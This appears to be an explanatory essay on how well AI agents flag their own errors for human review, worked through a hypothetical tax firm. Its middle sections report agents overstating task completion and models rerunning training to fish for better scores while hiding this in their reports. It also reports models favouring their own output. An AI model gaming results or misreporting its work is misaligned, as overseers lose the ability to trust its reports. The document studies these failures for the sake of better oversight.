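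*Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), a paper on workflows that combine several AI models, gives the share of all work that is wrong and still passes as π(1 − *r*), where π is the share that needs correcting and *r* is the share of errors that the system detects. For the tax firm this is 0.08 × 0.25, or 2% of all returns. Dividing that by the 89.4% of returns that pass gives the 2.2%.

A missing flag is evidence that the return is correct. The agent raises no flag on 95% of correct returns and 25% of wrong ones, so a missing flag is 3.8 times as likely when the return is correct. It therefore cuts the odds of an error by a factor of 3.8, from 80:920 before the agent reports to 20:874 afterwards.

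That factor describes the agent, but the error rate among unflagged returns also depends on how many returns were wrong to begin with. If the firm took on harder clients and 300 of 1,000 returns were wrong, the same agent would miss 75 of them, and about 10% of its unflagged returns would be wrong. The low miss rate of the Danish X-ray software was misleading for the same reason.

The absence of a flag was even weaker evidence in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The study covered ten AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer, and compared each agent's check of its first complete solution with the correct result. Solutions were right only 52% of the time when the check found no error, though 93% of the errors it reported were real. A deployer who judged these agents only by the accuracy of their warnings would think them very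 reliable. Correct solutions passed 90% of the time and wrong ones 39%, so a correct solution was only about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. The figures also imply that only about a third of the solutions were right.

### Is 2.2% good enough?

If a check costs $20 and an error costs $2,000, the firm can tolerate an error rate of up to 1% among the returns it doesn't read. At an error rate of 2.2%, the firm should read all 894 unflagged returns, because reading them would cost $17,880 and leaving them unread would cost $40,000 on average. This assumes that a check finds every error.

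If the agent applied a 0.99 threshold to accurate probabilities, each unflagged return would have at most a 1% chance of being wrong, and the firm would expect no more than nine errors among the 894. Twenty errors strongly suggest that the agent overrates its work or isn't following the threshold.

To bring the error rate among unflagged returns below 1%, the agent would have to flag at least 72 of the 80 wrong returns, or nine-tenths of them, without flagging any more correct ones. Eight errors would then remain among 882 unflagged returns, a rate of 0.9%. With 71 flagged, the rate would still be just above 1%, so catching three-quarters of the errors isn't enough here.

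The firm may spend less if it reads only the unflagged returns most likely to contain errors. Suppose 300 of the 894 unflagged returns include foreign income or payments from relatives, and these contain 15 of the 20 errors. Reading those 300 costs $6,000, and the five remaining errors cost $10,000. The total of $16,000 is less than the cost of reading all 894, and the error rate among the 594 unread returns is about 0.8%.

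These answers depend on whose losses the firm counts. If clients bear $1,500 of each $2,000 loss and the firm ignores that part, *w* falls to $500 and the tolerable rate rises to 4%. Leaving the returns unread then appears to cost $10,000, less than the $17,880 for reading them, so the agent's silence looks acceptable. But the same errors still cost $40,000 in total, and clients pay $30,000 of it. A firm that promised to cover its clients' losses would have to use the full $2,000.

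Checks also miss errors. If accountants found only 80% of them, reading the 894 returns would still prevent 16 errors worth $32,000. Reading pays for itself as long as they find at least nine of the 20. But their accuracy may fall as they have more returns to read. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who becomes less reliable as requests accumulate, and concludes that the best threshold depends on the reviewer's workload. A very cautious agent could therefore make each check less useful by asking for too many.

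### Why an error and a missing flag go together

An AI agent often misses an error for the same reason it made the error. If nothing in the file shows that the client's brother owns the business where the client works, the agent has no reason to treat the brother's payment as wages or to doubt that it was a gift. Its confidence may be reasonable given what it has read.

Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, quotes the philosopher Maria Lasonen-Aarnio on climbers who double-check their equipment. To double-check only after making a mistake, a climber would have to respond to a mistake she had not detected. Climbers avoid this problem by checking every time, a practice the tax firm hopes to stop.

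In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six AI models for this kind of failure. The models answered questions about medical images and then judged whether their answers were right. On average they accepted 71% of the wrong answers, and each model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers. Hiding the first answer and asking the model to start again didn't solve the problem, because 79% of the time the new answer matched or was compatible with the original mistake. These were small models, and the strongest current systems may do better. But a firm that plans to have the same model prepare each return twice and flag any differences could miss mistakes that the model repeats.

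Sometimes a model has the information to catch its own error and doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) placed identical errors in a user's message and in the model's own earlier output. Across 14 models, it found a "blind spot" of 64.5% for errors that the models corrected in the user's message but not in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that probes, tools that read a model's internal states, can detect errors that its stated confidence doesn't reveal. Agolli argues that a model may contain information about its errors that it can't use when assessing its own work.

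The two causes need different remedies. A prompt or a probe may bring out information that the model already has, but neither can supply information it lacks, such as the name of the brother's business. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a second look by the same model can still help, for instance when the model compares several attempts, tests a specific claim or looks up a source. It adds that shared blind spots can persist if nobody examines the claim or the evidence can't settle it.

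Repeating the same check helps less than running independent checks would. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, imagines a set of answers, half of them wrong, and a checker that misses 30% of errors on average. If the checks were independent, about 0.2% of the answers that passed five checks would be wrong. But the errors that survive the first check tend to be those the checker is bad at catching. With a moderate correlation between checks, 4.7% of the answers that passed all five would be wrong, about 20 times as many.

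Han also proves that if the checker can never catch some of the errors, there is a floor below which no number of checks can bring the error rate. Suppose that ten of the tax agent's 20 missed errors depend on facts that aren't in the files. Even if repeated checks caught the other ten and raised no false alarms, ten of the remaining 884 returns would be wrong, and that 1.1% error rate is still above the firm's limit. Han recommends a different family of model or a different source of evidence instead of more checks. For the brother's payment, the firm could ask the client who owns the business.

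### Reading a random sample

The tax firm can estimate the error rate among unflagged returns by having accountants audit a random sample of them. The number they need to audit depends on how sure the firm wants to be.

If a share *b* of the unflagged returns is wrong, the probability that *n* random audits find no errors is (1 − *b*)ⁿ. With *b* at 1%, this falls below 5% once *n* reaches 299. So if the firm audits 299 random unflagged returns and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that their error rate is below 1%. The audits cost $5,980, a third of the price of reading everything.

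Geifman and El-Yaniv use a more general version of this calculation, which also covers samples that contain errors. The firm needs 473 audits to support the same claim if it finds one error, and 628 if it finds two. These figures apply to the agent's performance on a large supply of similar returns. To make the claim about this batch of 894 alone, the firm would need only about 250 clean audits, because each audit leaves one fewer return unchecked.

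Small audits can be falsely reassuring. With 20 errors among the 894 returns, a random sample of 50 has roughly a one in three chance of containing none. A sample of 299 would contain six or seven on average, and almost certainly at least one.

The arithmetic also assumes that the accountants catch every error. If they catch only 80%, the firm needs 373 clean audits instead of 299. The sample has to be random too, because an accountant who picks returns that look interesting or quick to read learns little about the others.

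Planting mistakes in some returns and counting how many the agent flags would be useful to the firm, but the test needs the system's own errors. Han warns that a checker can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss the ones its own system makes. *Jev-LiteMAS* adds that planted errors don't show how common errors are in ordinary work.

### The barge with nobody on board

American judges have a test for carelessness that looks much like the escalation threshold. It comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge's hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. But the attendant had gone ashore the previous evening, so nobody was on board to notice the leak, and the barge sank with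 its cargo of flour.

Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless in leaving it unattended. He said that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (*P*), the size of the resulting loss (*L*) and the burden of taking precautions (*B*). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if *B* is less than *P* × *L*.

For the tax firm, *B* is the $20 cost of checking a return, *P* is the 2.2% error rate and *L* is the $2,000 loss. The expected loss on each unflagged return is about $45, so the firm was negligent not to read them. If the agent had flagged 72 of the wrong returns, the expected loss would be about $18 and the firm would pass the test.

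But the two calculations can give different answers. Hand was concerned with the danger that a loose barge poses to everyone around it, so *L* includes other people's losses. A firm that counts only its own $500 may choose a sensible threshold for its profits and still be negligent toward its clients. The agent's threshold also relies on its own estimate of how likely it is to be right, and that estimate can be wrong even when the agent claims to be 99.5% sure. A court would presumably ask instead what risk a reasonable firm would have recognised.

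Feldman and Kim (2005), in *The Hand Rule and United States v. Carroll Towing Co. Reconsidered*, point out that *P* should often be the amount by which the precaution reduces the risk, and that this amount can depend on what the other side does. Suppose the clients read their own returns before filing and catch 12 of the 20 errors. The firm's reading would then prevent only eight errors, worth $16,000, and would no longer justify its cost of $17,880. Feldman and Kim show that a court can reach different results depending on whether it considers how careful the other side was or how careful the other side should have been.

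Hand said only that the algebra "possibly" helped to make the idea clearer. He left open whether custom might allow attendants to go ashore at night. The court held only that the owner should have had someone on board during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had a good excuse.

The formula is also only a test for negligence, and as Feldman and Kim note, liability depends on the legal rule that applies. Robert Boyle's penalty for filing late didn't depend on whether checking the deadline would have been worth the effort, so the formula would not have helped him. Nor can a lawyer who files an invented citation defend it by showing that the burden of checking would have exceeded the expected harm.

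Where negligence is the test, a client could point to a cheaper precaution that the firm failed to take, such as the audit of 299 returns. She needn't prove that it should have read all 894. The audit would have cost $5,980 and, on average, found errors worth about $13,400, before the firm used the result to decide whether to read the rest.

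## How well AI agents and human reviewers pick out the work that needs checking

In the hypothetical tax firm, the AI agent flagged 60 of the 80 returns that were wrong. Researchers have tested how well real AI agents recognise their own mistakes, mostly on coding tasks and yes-or-no decisions, with generally discouraging results. But human reviewers miss errors too, so the firm is choosing between two imperfect ways of finding them.

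### Eight models with very different thresholds

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a person would rate higher. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

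The researchers usually gave the model a clue about how likely its prediction was to be right, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. They compared clues of different strengths to estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold. GPT-5-mini's was 53%, so it would act on a prediction little better than a coin toss. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B the threshold was above 100%, so they would probably escalate most cases even if the prediction was certain to be right.

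Model size didn't explain the differences. The larger of two Qwen3.5 models had the higher threshold (81% versus 56%), but OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had a much lower threshold than the smaller GPT-5-nano (53% versus 91%). If a provider switched the tax firm's AI agent from one model to another, the number of flags could fall sharply even though the returns and the firm's instructions stayed the same.

The researchers then removed the clues to work out each model's estimate of its own accuracy. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of a model and a type of case (66%). GPT-5-mini's average estimate was close, at 80% against a real accuracy of 78%, but a firm that tested only the average would have missed large errors on particular types of case. The model's estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one type of loan application and 27 points too high on one type of Wikipedia comment.

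These estimates are indirect, because the researchers inferred the models' confidence from how often they escalated when given no clue, rather than asking them. That method assumes that a model's escalation rate falls steadily as accuracy rises, which wasn't true for several models.

Better prompts helped the models choose between implementing and escalating. The researchers told two models that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. In some runs, they also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model chose correctly.

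| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help Qwen3.5-9B escalate well. Its predictions improved, but it also escalated less, which cancelled out the gain. When it was also told the costs, it could weigh them in deciding whether to escalate.

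A deployer can easily do the same by telling its AI agent how much harm an error would do and how much work a check takes. But even the best result left about one decision in eight wrong, and these models had the great advantage of being told the odds. Nobody can tell the tax firm's AI agent how often a payment from a client's brother turns out to be wages. The agent has to estimate that itself, and other experiments suggest that making that estimate is the harder part.

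### Confidence in finished work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three leading models of the time attempt 100 difficult coding tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished code change and estimated the probability that it worked. It could look around the code but couldn't run tests.

| | Average estimate | Changes that worked |
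|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Scaling down all the estimates can correct overconfidence, but to choose what to check, a deployer also needs the failures to receive lower estimates than the successes. One measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where 50% is no better than guessing. The models scored 58%, 55% and 51%. Rescaling made GPT's estimates almost perfectly calibrated, but it can't change which code gets the higher estimate, so the rescaled estimates would still give a reviewer little idea of where to start.

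Looking at the finished work may even have made the estimates worse. All three models did slightly better at telling successes from failures before anyone had written any code, although with only 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. One model gave a task a 45% chance of success because the right setting would be hard to find without looking it up. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed.

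Asking Claude for its confidence during the work didn't help either. On 97% of tasks, Claude became less confident as it worked, but its confidence fell about as far on the tasks it completed correctly as on those it didn't. A rule to call in a human whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted correct and incorrect work alike.

The most useful change was to tell the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the code was correct. The share of failed tasks that it confidently passed fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a faulty one-line fix an 85% chance of being correct. The reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it noticed that another part of the program would discard the result. For Gemini and Claude, the new instruction seems to have lowered the estimates more on bad work than on good work. For GPT, it lowered both by about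 the same amount, so it didn't help tell good work from bad. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 a task, still far less than the $20 for an accountant.

Newer models succeed at much harder coding work, but they aren't necessarily better at knowing when they have failed. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) asked AI agents to predict their own scores on long, specialised tasks, and on average their predictions were too high. The smallest model was the most overconfident, while the medium and large ones were similar to each other. More reasoning made almost no difference. This is consistent with the results for GPT-5-mini, because reasoning can help a model act sensibly on odds it already knows without helping it work out those odds.

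The agents also rarely turned down help from a weaker specialist. On a set of astronomy questions, they tended to rely on a specialist model even though they would have done better answering the questions themselves. So an AI agent can also misjudge who should make a decision, and escalate a question to someone less able to answer it.

An AI agent's confidence may be a better guide to whether its work is correct on short questions with one right answer than on software, but there is still little evidence for this. A tax return contains both kinds of work, so the agent's confidence that it copied a bank's interest figure correctly may deserve some trust even if its confidence about the brother's payment does not.

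### "Done"

Deployers usually see a message saying that the work is finished, perhaps with a list of what the AI agent did, and seldom see a probability.

*AgentSWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents can build other AI agents to order. Nine of the final reports on building and improving agents made claims that the record of the work didn't support, and all nine said the job was complete. Another 21 reports described the job as only partly done or failed, and the record contradicted none of them. One report called a web-research agent complete and said all its citations worked, although the previous round of feedback had found no matching citations.

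The terminal agents in the study by Luo, Wei and colleagues showed the same imbalance. An admission of failure is usually true, perhaps because an AI agent has little reason to invent one. These counts don't show how reliable claims of success are, because that also depends on how many of them were true.

Some misleading reports contain nothing false about the work the agent did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 235 (69.3%) of the unfaithful claims it found as overstated success. In one case, an AI agent made the requested changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done." But it had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the person who asked for the changes didn't receive them. Similarly, a tax AI agent could prepare a flawless return but save it in another client's folder, and arithmetic checks wouldn't catch the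 mistake.

Asking an AI agent to check its work again may not help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which analysed 20,574 real coding sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to re-verify a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent said it had reviewed everything and all ten items were complete. The developer then tried the feature and got an error, because the database lacked a column that the feature needed. In legal terms, a specific answer to a specific question gave the developer something better than silence, but the answer was wrong.

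In these cases the AI agent may not have noticed the problem, but the agents in an experiment by the research group Epoch AI did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had to invent a new way of training AI models. Neither made much progress, and both started repeating nearly identical training runs so that luck would eventually produce a better score. Their reasoning showed that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that the extra runs were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

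Owen and Bye don't claim to know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. Either way, the researchers had to check every result themselves, which removed much of the benefit of using AI. They found the problem in the transcripts rather than the reports. A deployer that keeps its AI agent's log but reads only the final message may therefore be ignoring the more informative record.

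*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) also found that AI agents often left work unfinished and commonly gave a misleading account of it. It suggests that training may reward work that looks complete without reliably distinguishing it from work that is complete. If so, a deployer shouldn't expect more capable models alone to solve the problem.

### Problems that nobody asked about

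An AI agent's answer can be correct and still need a human's attention. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of professional tax work from Surge AI, a company that sells AI training services, describes a condo owner named Anna who moved out in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. Homeowners can usually exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the property for two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly told Anna that either date would qualify, but didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027.

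Every statement in that answer was right, so a confidence threshold would not have caught the omission, however well calibrated the agent was. An English solicitor who knew about the deadline would probably have had to mention it. An AI agent can mention the deadline only if it recognises that it matters to Anna, which takes judgement.

Epoch AI has found similar weaknesses when it gives models its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that its October round gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. It limited their output so severely that 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It then confidently presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do,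 when it should have flagged them, so a reader who skimmed the report would have seen no warning.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This matters for any deployer that relies on an AI agent to flag its own work for checking, because the agent stays silent when it judges that work to be good enough. If it can't recognize a better version, it has little reason to ask for one.

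It isn't clear how much of this is favouritism and how much is generally poor judgement. In the coding experiment by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT rated its own code 23 percentage points higher than other models' code, while Gemini rated GPT's code 19 points higher than its own. Both were overconfident about code from every model. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that more capable ones were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more so. So a firm that has a different model review its returns may remove the favouritism, but the second model may still approve them too readily.

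### When every model makes the same mistake

A firm might try to avoid these problems by asking several models and escalating whenever they disagree. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested this idea on an early step in checking an AI agent's work, which is deciding what kind of check each rule needs.

A few lines of code can check whether a company kept its records for 24 months, but deciding whether a disclosure was adequate takes judgement. Many rules require both. If a firm must disclose any material conflict of interest within three business days, a program can count the days, but someone has to decide whether the conflict was material. If a model wrongly classifies the whole rule as one a program can check, the program will pass every disclosure that arrives on time, and nobody will review whether the firm disclosed the right things.

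Rhodes broke rules from six collections into 832 separate conditions and asked four models from three companies whether a fixed check could settle each one. Repeating the questions with varied wording produced about 22,000 answers. The models agreed almost perfectly on the easy cases but often disagreed on 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and American financial guidance. On these, GPT-4o wrongly sent most of the checkable conditions to a judge, while Llama 3.1 was more likely to wrongly assign matters of judgement to a program.

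Those disagreements were useful. When all four models said that a fixed check would do, they were right 97% of the time, because they could all be wrong only if even the most cautious model made the mistake.

Agreement among the four models gave little protection on the 73 conditions that governed a real AI agent making credit decisions. Of these conditions, 24 needed judgement. GPT-4o, the most cautious model on regulations, was the least cautious here and said that a fixed check would do for 71% of the 24. The other models said so for 62%, 46% and 29%. If their mistakes had been independent, all four would have been wrong together on about 6% of the 24, which is one or two conditions. They were wrong together on seven, which were all the mistakes of this kind that the most careful model made. When all four said that a fixed check would do, they were right only 83% of the time.

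Shared errors are the worst kind for a deployer because they produce no warning. If one model treats the brother's payment as a gift and another treats it as wages, the firm can see from the disagreement that somebody should check. If all of them wrongly treat it as a gift, their agreement looks like strong evidence. The firm can then be worse off than if it had used only one model, because it is more confident in the same error.

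The three models in the coding experiment had the same problem. Before starting work, they all agreed in 87% of cases on whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they were told to look for bugs in the finished code, they agreed in only 44% of cases, but 38% of their shared predictions were correct.

Rhodes also gave the models more detailed instructions and worked examples. The models then disagreed much less on the regulations, but on the conditions where they had disagreed before and now answered unanimously, they were right only 58% of the time. They would have done better on those conditions by always answering that a fixed check was enough. A deployer that keeps rewriting its instructions until two models agree may therefore get fewer flags without reducing errors.

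The exact percentages are uncertain because only 24 of the credit agent's conditions needed judgement, 20 of which needed both a program and a judge, and because another model supplied the answers treated as correct for the regulations. The four models are fairly old, although a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse on the credit agent's rules, assigning 92% of the judgement conditions to a program.

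Rhodes's remedy is to write the proposed check and test it. The check must rely on facts that the AI agent can't write itself, change its result when those facts change, and give the same result when someone rewords the record. For example, one of the credit agent's rules said that it must not record a customer's consent without getting it. A program can't verify this by reading the consent field, because the agent fills in that field. Similarly, the tax firm shouldn't accept a box marked "client confirmed this was a gift" if the tax agent ticks the box.

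The tests rejected five of the seven conditions on which all four models had been wrong. But they also rejected many good checks, so the method removed only 27% of the work for a judge, compared with 56% if the firm trusted the models whenever they were unanimous.

### A trading agent that rewrote its own rules

Most of these experiments ended when the model gave its answer. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) followed an AI agent for seven and a half weeks while it managed investments with simulated money at live market prices. Ordinary software monitored the prices and carried out the trading rules. Each night the AI agent reviewed the day and proposed changes to those rules.

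For the first two and a half weeks, every proposed change needed the human operator's approval. He approved four of the six. The two he rejected were well argued and passed all the automatic checks. Both would have meant buying more shares after a rise in price, and he turned them down because he thought the rise in semiconductor shares was temporary.

For the next five weeks, the agent's nightly changes took effect without approval if they passed the checks. All 56 changes passed. They included 19 new rules, 11 of which the operator later removed, typically after about eight days. One night the agent added the same rule to four strategies, and all four copies stayed in force for more than a week.

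Zhang warns that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong, since the operator may have been reorganising a strategy for other reasons. The experiment had only one operator, who is also an author of the paper. One setting let all the agent's changes through, so the agent wasn't choosing which ones he should see, and the experiment doesn't measure how well an AI agent escalates. It does show what can happen when nobody reads an agent's work in advance. The human review came about a week late, and with real money the rules could have caused losses in the meantime.

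The automatic checks compared each change with the current version of the strategy and made sure that the agent hadn't given itself more authority, but they didn't assess whether a trade was wise. The tax firm's software diagnostics have the same limit, since they can confirm that an amount reported as a gift is in the right box but not that it was a gift.

An AI agent's review of its own work can still be useful, even if nobody should rely on it to flag every problem. On the first night of the recorded period, the agent noticed that one strategy expressed its limits in percentages and its target as a decimal, so the limits had no effect. It proposed a correction, which the operator approved.

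### What human reviewers miss

Zhang's operator missed things too. All four live strategies once sat in draft form for days, so the software wasn't monitoring them and their stop-losses, the rules that sell a falling share, weren't working. Every page of the system showed the strategies as normal. Another time, the system showed the time he had placed an order as the time of the trade, and he misunderstood his position for 17 hours. He found the most serious problems himself, by reading records rather than through the approval screens.

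A reviewer can only judge what the screen shows. Zhang dealt with this by putting a permanent "not monitored" label on any strategy the software wasn't monitoring. The tax firm could do the same by marking each return "not read by an accountant" until one has read it. The label would stop people from mistaking the absence of a flag for approval, though it wouldn't find any errors.

During the second period, Zhang's operator approved 53 of the changes that came through his chat with the agent and rejected one. He had probably asked for many of these changes, since they came out of conversations with him, so the high approval rate isn't strong evidence of carelessness. He was much stricter with changes the agent proposed on its own initiative. Like the Claude Code users, he seems to have used his judgement when a change called for it. Requiring people to approve everything gives them less reason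 to stay alert.

The volume of work makes this worse. The coding tasks in the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues required changes averaging 107 lines across four files. A developer running three AI agents, each finishing four such tasks a day, would have to read nearly 1,300 lines of unfamiliar code daily. Developers may be tempted to read the agents' summaries instead, but these are the least reliable part of the agents' output.

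Accountants face a different problem when most of the returns are correct. If only 20 of 894 unflagged returns contain errors, an accountant will read about 45 returns for each one that needs correcting. After an afternoon of finding no errors, the accountant will struggle to read the next return as though it might be wrong. Skill doesn't remove this problem, as the Danish radiologists and the opposing lawyers in *Noland* showed.

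Plausible work may raise people's confidence as easily as it raised the models'. The model that raised its estimate from 45% to 82% had seen only a sensible-looking solution, and an accountant who opens a neat return with an explanation for every figure could react in the same way. The firm could ask its accountants to name the item most likely to be wrong before they approve a return, and could hide the AI agent's explanation until they have looked at the client's documents. Asking the models to search for faults helped two of the three, and would take little effort to try with people.

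Human review also takes time. Zhang's operator took a median of 8.8 hours to decide on the agent's first six proposals, and one decision took more than three days over a weekend. Such delays were acceptable for a long-term investment strategy but would not be on the last day for filing tax returns.

### When the AI agent's choice is worth having

A deployer can use an imperfect AI agent to decide what to read first without assuming that the work it doesn't flag is correct. The agent's selection catches more errors than a random selection of the same size if the share of errors it catches is larger than the share of work it flags. The tax firm's agent catches 75% of errors by flagging 10.6% of returns, so it finds about seven times as many errors as an accountant would by picking 106 returns at random.

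The terminal agents in the study by Luo, Wei and colleagues did much worse by this test, even though 93% of their warnings were correct. About 67% of their solutions were wrong, so a reviewer who picked solutions at random would have found errors at that rate. The solutions the agents flagged were only about 1.4 times as likely to contain an error. When most of the work is bad, it takes little skill to give accurate warnings, and a deployer should probably read everything or stop using the agent.

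Whether checking selected work is better than checking all of it depends on how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose accountants catch 90% of the errors in the returns they check when they are fresh, but only 60% when they have to rush through all 1,000 returns. As before, a check costs $20 and an uncaught error costs $2,000.

| What the accountants read | Errors caught, out of 80 | Cost of checks and missed errors |
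|---|---|---|
| 106 returns at random | about 8 | about $147,000 |
| The 106 flagged returns | 54 | $54,120 |
| All 1,000 returns, rushed | 48 | $84,000 |
| All 1,000 returns, fresh | 72 | $36,000 |

On these figures, the firm's best option is to read every return carefully, followed by reading only the returns the AI agent selects, and then by reading every return badly. Reading everything is cheaper than using the agent's selection as long as the accountants catch at least about 79% of the errors. The firm can influence that rate by hiring more people or starting earlier in the season, so it can't treat the accountants' fatigue as a fixed reason to leave returns unread.

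The AI agent's catch rate matters just as much, and the firm has to measure it on its own returns because it can't take the rate from a published experiment. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested differed too much from each other, and even one model could be too cautious about loans and not cautious enough about comments.

The firm can estimate what share of errors the AI flags by having the accountants also check a random sample of the unflagged returns. Suppose they find 60 errors in the flagged returns and seven in a random 299 of the 894 unflagged ones. That suggests about 21 errors in all the unflagged returns, which would mean the AI flagged 60 of 81 errors, or 74%. With only seven errors in the sample, the true rate could be roughly 60% to 90%. The firm would need several seasons of samples from the same model to narrow that range.

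## Training AI agents to flag work that needs checking

The tax firm can measure how many errors its AI agent flags, but the provider can do more to raise that number because it trains the model. Once a model has learned to predict text, developers give it tasks, score its attempts and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. This training makes flagging more common only if flagging raises the score, and under most scoring methods it doesn't.

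### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. An unsure student should always guess, since only a guess can earn a point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, the standard tests developers use to compare models, gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its marking guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained errors.

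One of the nine is SWE-bench, which counts how many real software problems an AI agent fixes. An agent that stops because a bug report could mean two things gets the same score as one that picks the wrong meaning and breaks the program. If a developer trains for high scores on tests like this, the agent will tend to pick a meaning and carry on.

Human preferences make the problem worse. Developers often train models on human ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. A tax agent trained on such ratings would probably learn that people prefer a return with no questions attached.

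All this gives models a reason to bluff, though it doesn't show how much of their overconfidence comes from grading.

### Making it pay to hold back

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer, zero for "I don't know", and minus three for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* scores *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average if it answers, which is more than zero only when *p* is above 0.75.

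| Chance of being right | Expected score for answering, no penalty | Expected score for answering, three-point penalty | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues set the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*) so that a model answers only when its chance of being right is above *t*. The tax firm's threshold of 0.99 would need a penalty of 99 points, which matches the firm's costs. Leaving a return unflagged saves the firm $20 on a check if the return is correct. If it is wrong, the firm loses $2,000 less the $20 saved, or $1,980, which is 99 times as much.

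Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the question, so that the model can adjust how cautious it is. A tester can then change the threshold and check whether the model answers more or fewer questions accordingly. They also want the penalties in the main benchmarks, because a few special tests of honesty can't outweigh many tests that reward guessing.

A penalty like this teaches a model to judge whether its confidence is above or below one threshold. To know which returns to read first, the firm needs the agent to state a probability for each one honestly. A proper scoring rule grades stated probabilities so that a model does best, on average, by reporting the probability it actually believes.

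The best-known example is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a model is right about a certain kind of payment 70% of the time. If its stated probability is 70%, its average score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A stated probability of 100% would average 0.30, and 50% would average 0.25.

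In general, a model that gives a probability of *q* when the true probability is *p* gets an average score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on *q*, so the model gets the lowest, and best, score when *q* equals *p*. Squaring is essential because the model would otherwise learn to exaggerate its confidence. If the score were just the size of the gap between the model's answer and the outcome, and the true probability were 70%, an answer of 70% would score 0.42 on average and an answer of 100% only 0.30.

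### Worked examples of when to escalate

The most direct way to teach a model when to escalate is to show it examples of the reasoning. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did this with Qwen3.5-9B, one of the models whose poor choices they had measured:

1. Each example described a case, such as a hotel booking, with a clue about how often predictions for cases like it were right.
2. It also said how much worse a wrong answer was than escalating, from 2 to 50 times.
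3. The model answer took the accuracy from the clue, worked out the error rate, multiplied it by the cost of an error and compared the result with the cost of escalating, which counted as 1.
4. The researchers trained the model on hotel bookings, loans and Wikipedia comments, and kept the film ratings back for testing.

For example, if predictions are right 91% of the time and an error is 20 times as bad as escalating, then acting is on average 0.09 × 20 = 1.8 times as bad as escalating, so the model should escalate. If an error is only 10 times as bad, acting is on average 0.9 times as bad as escalating, so the model should act.

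After training, the model made almost no mistakes on any of the four kinds of case. It chose correctly every time on the film ratings, so it had probably learned a general method.

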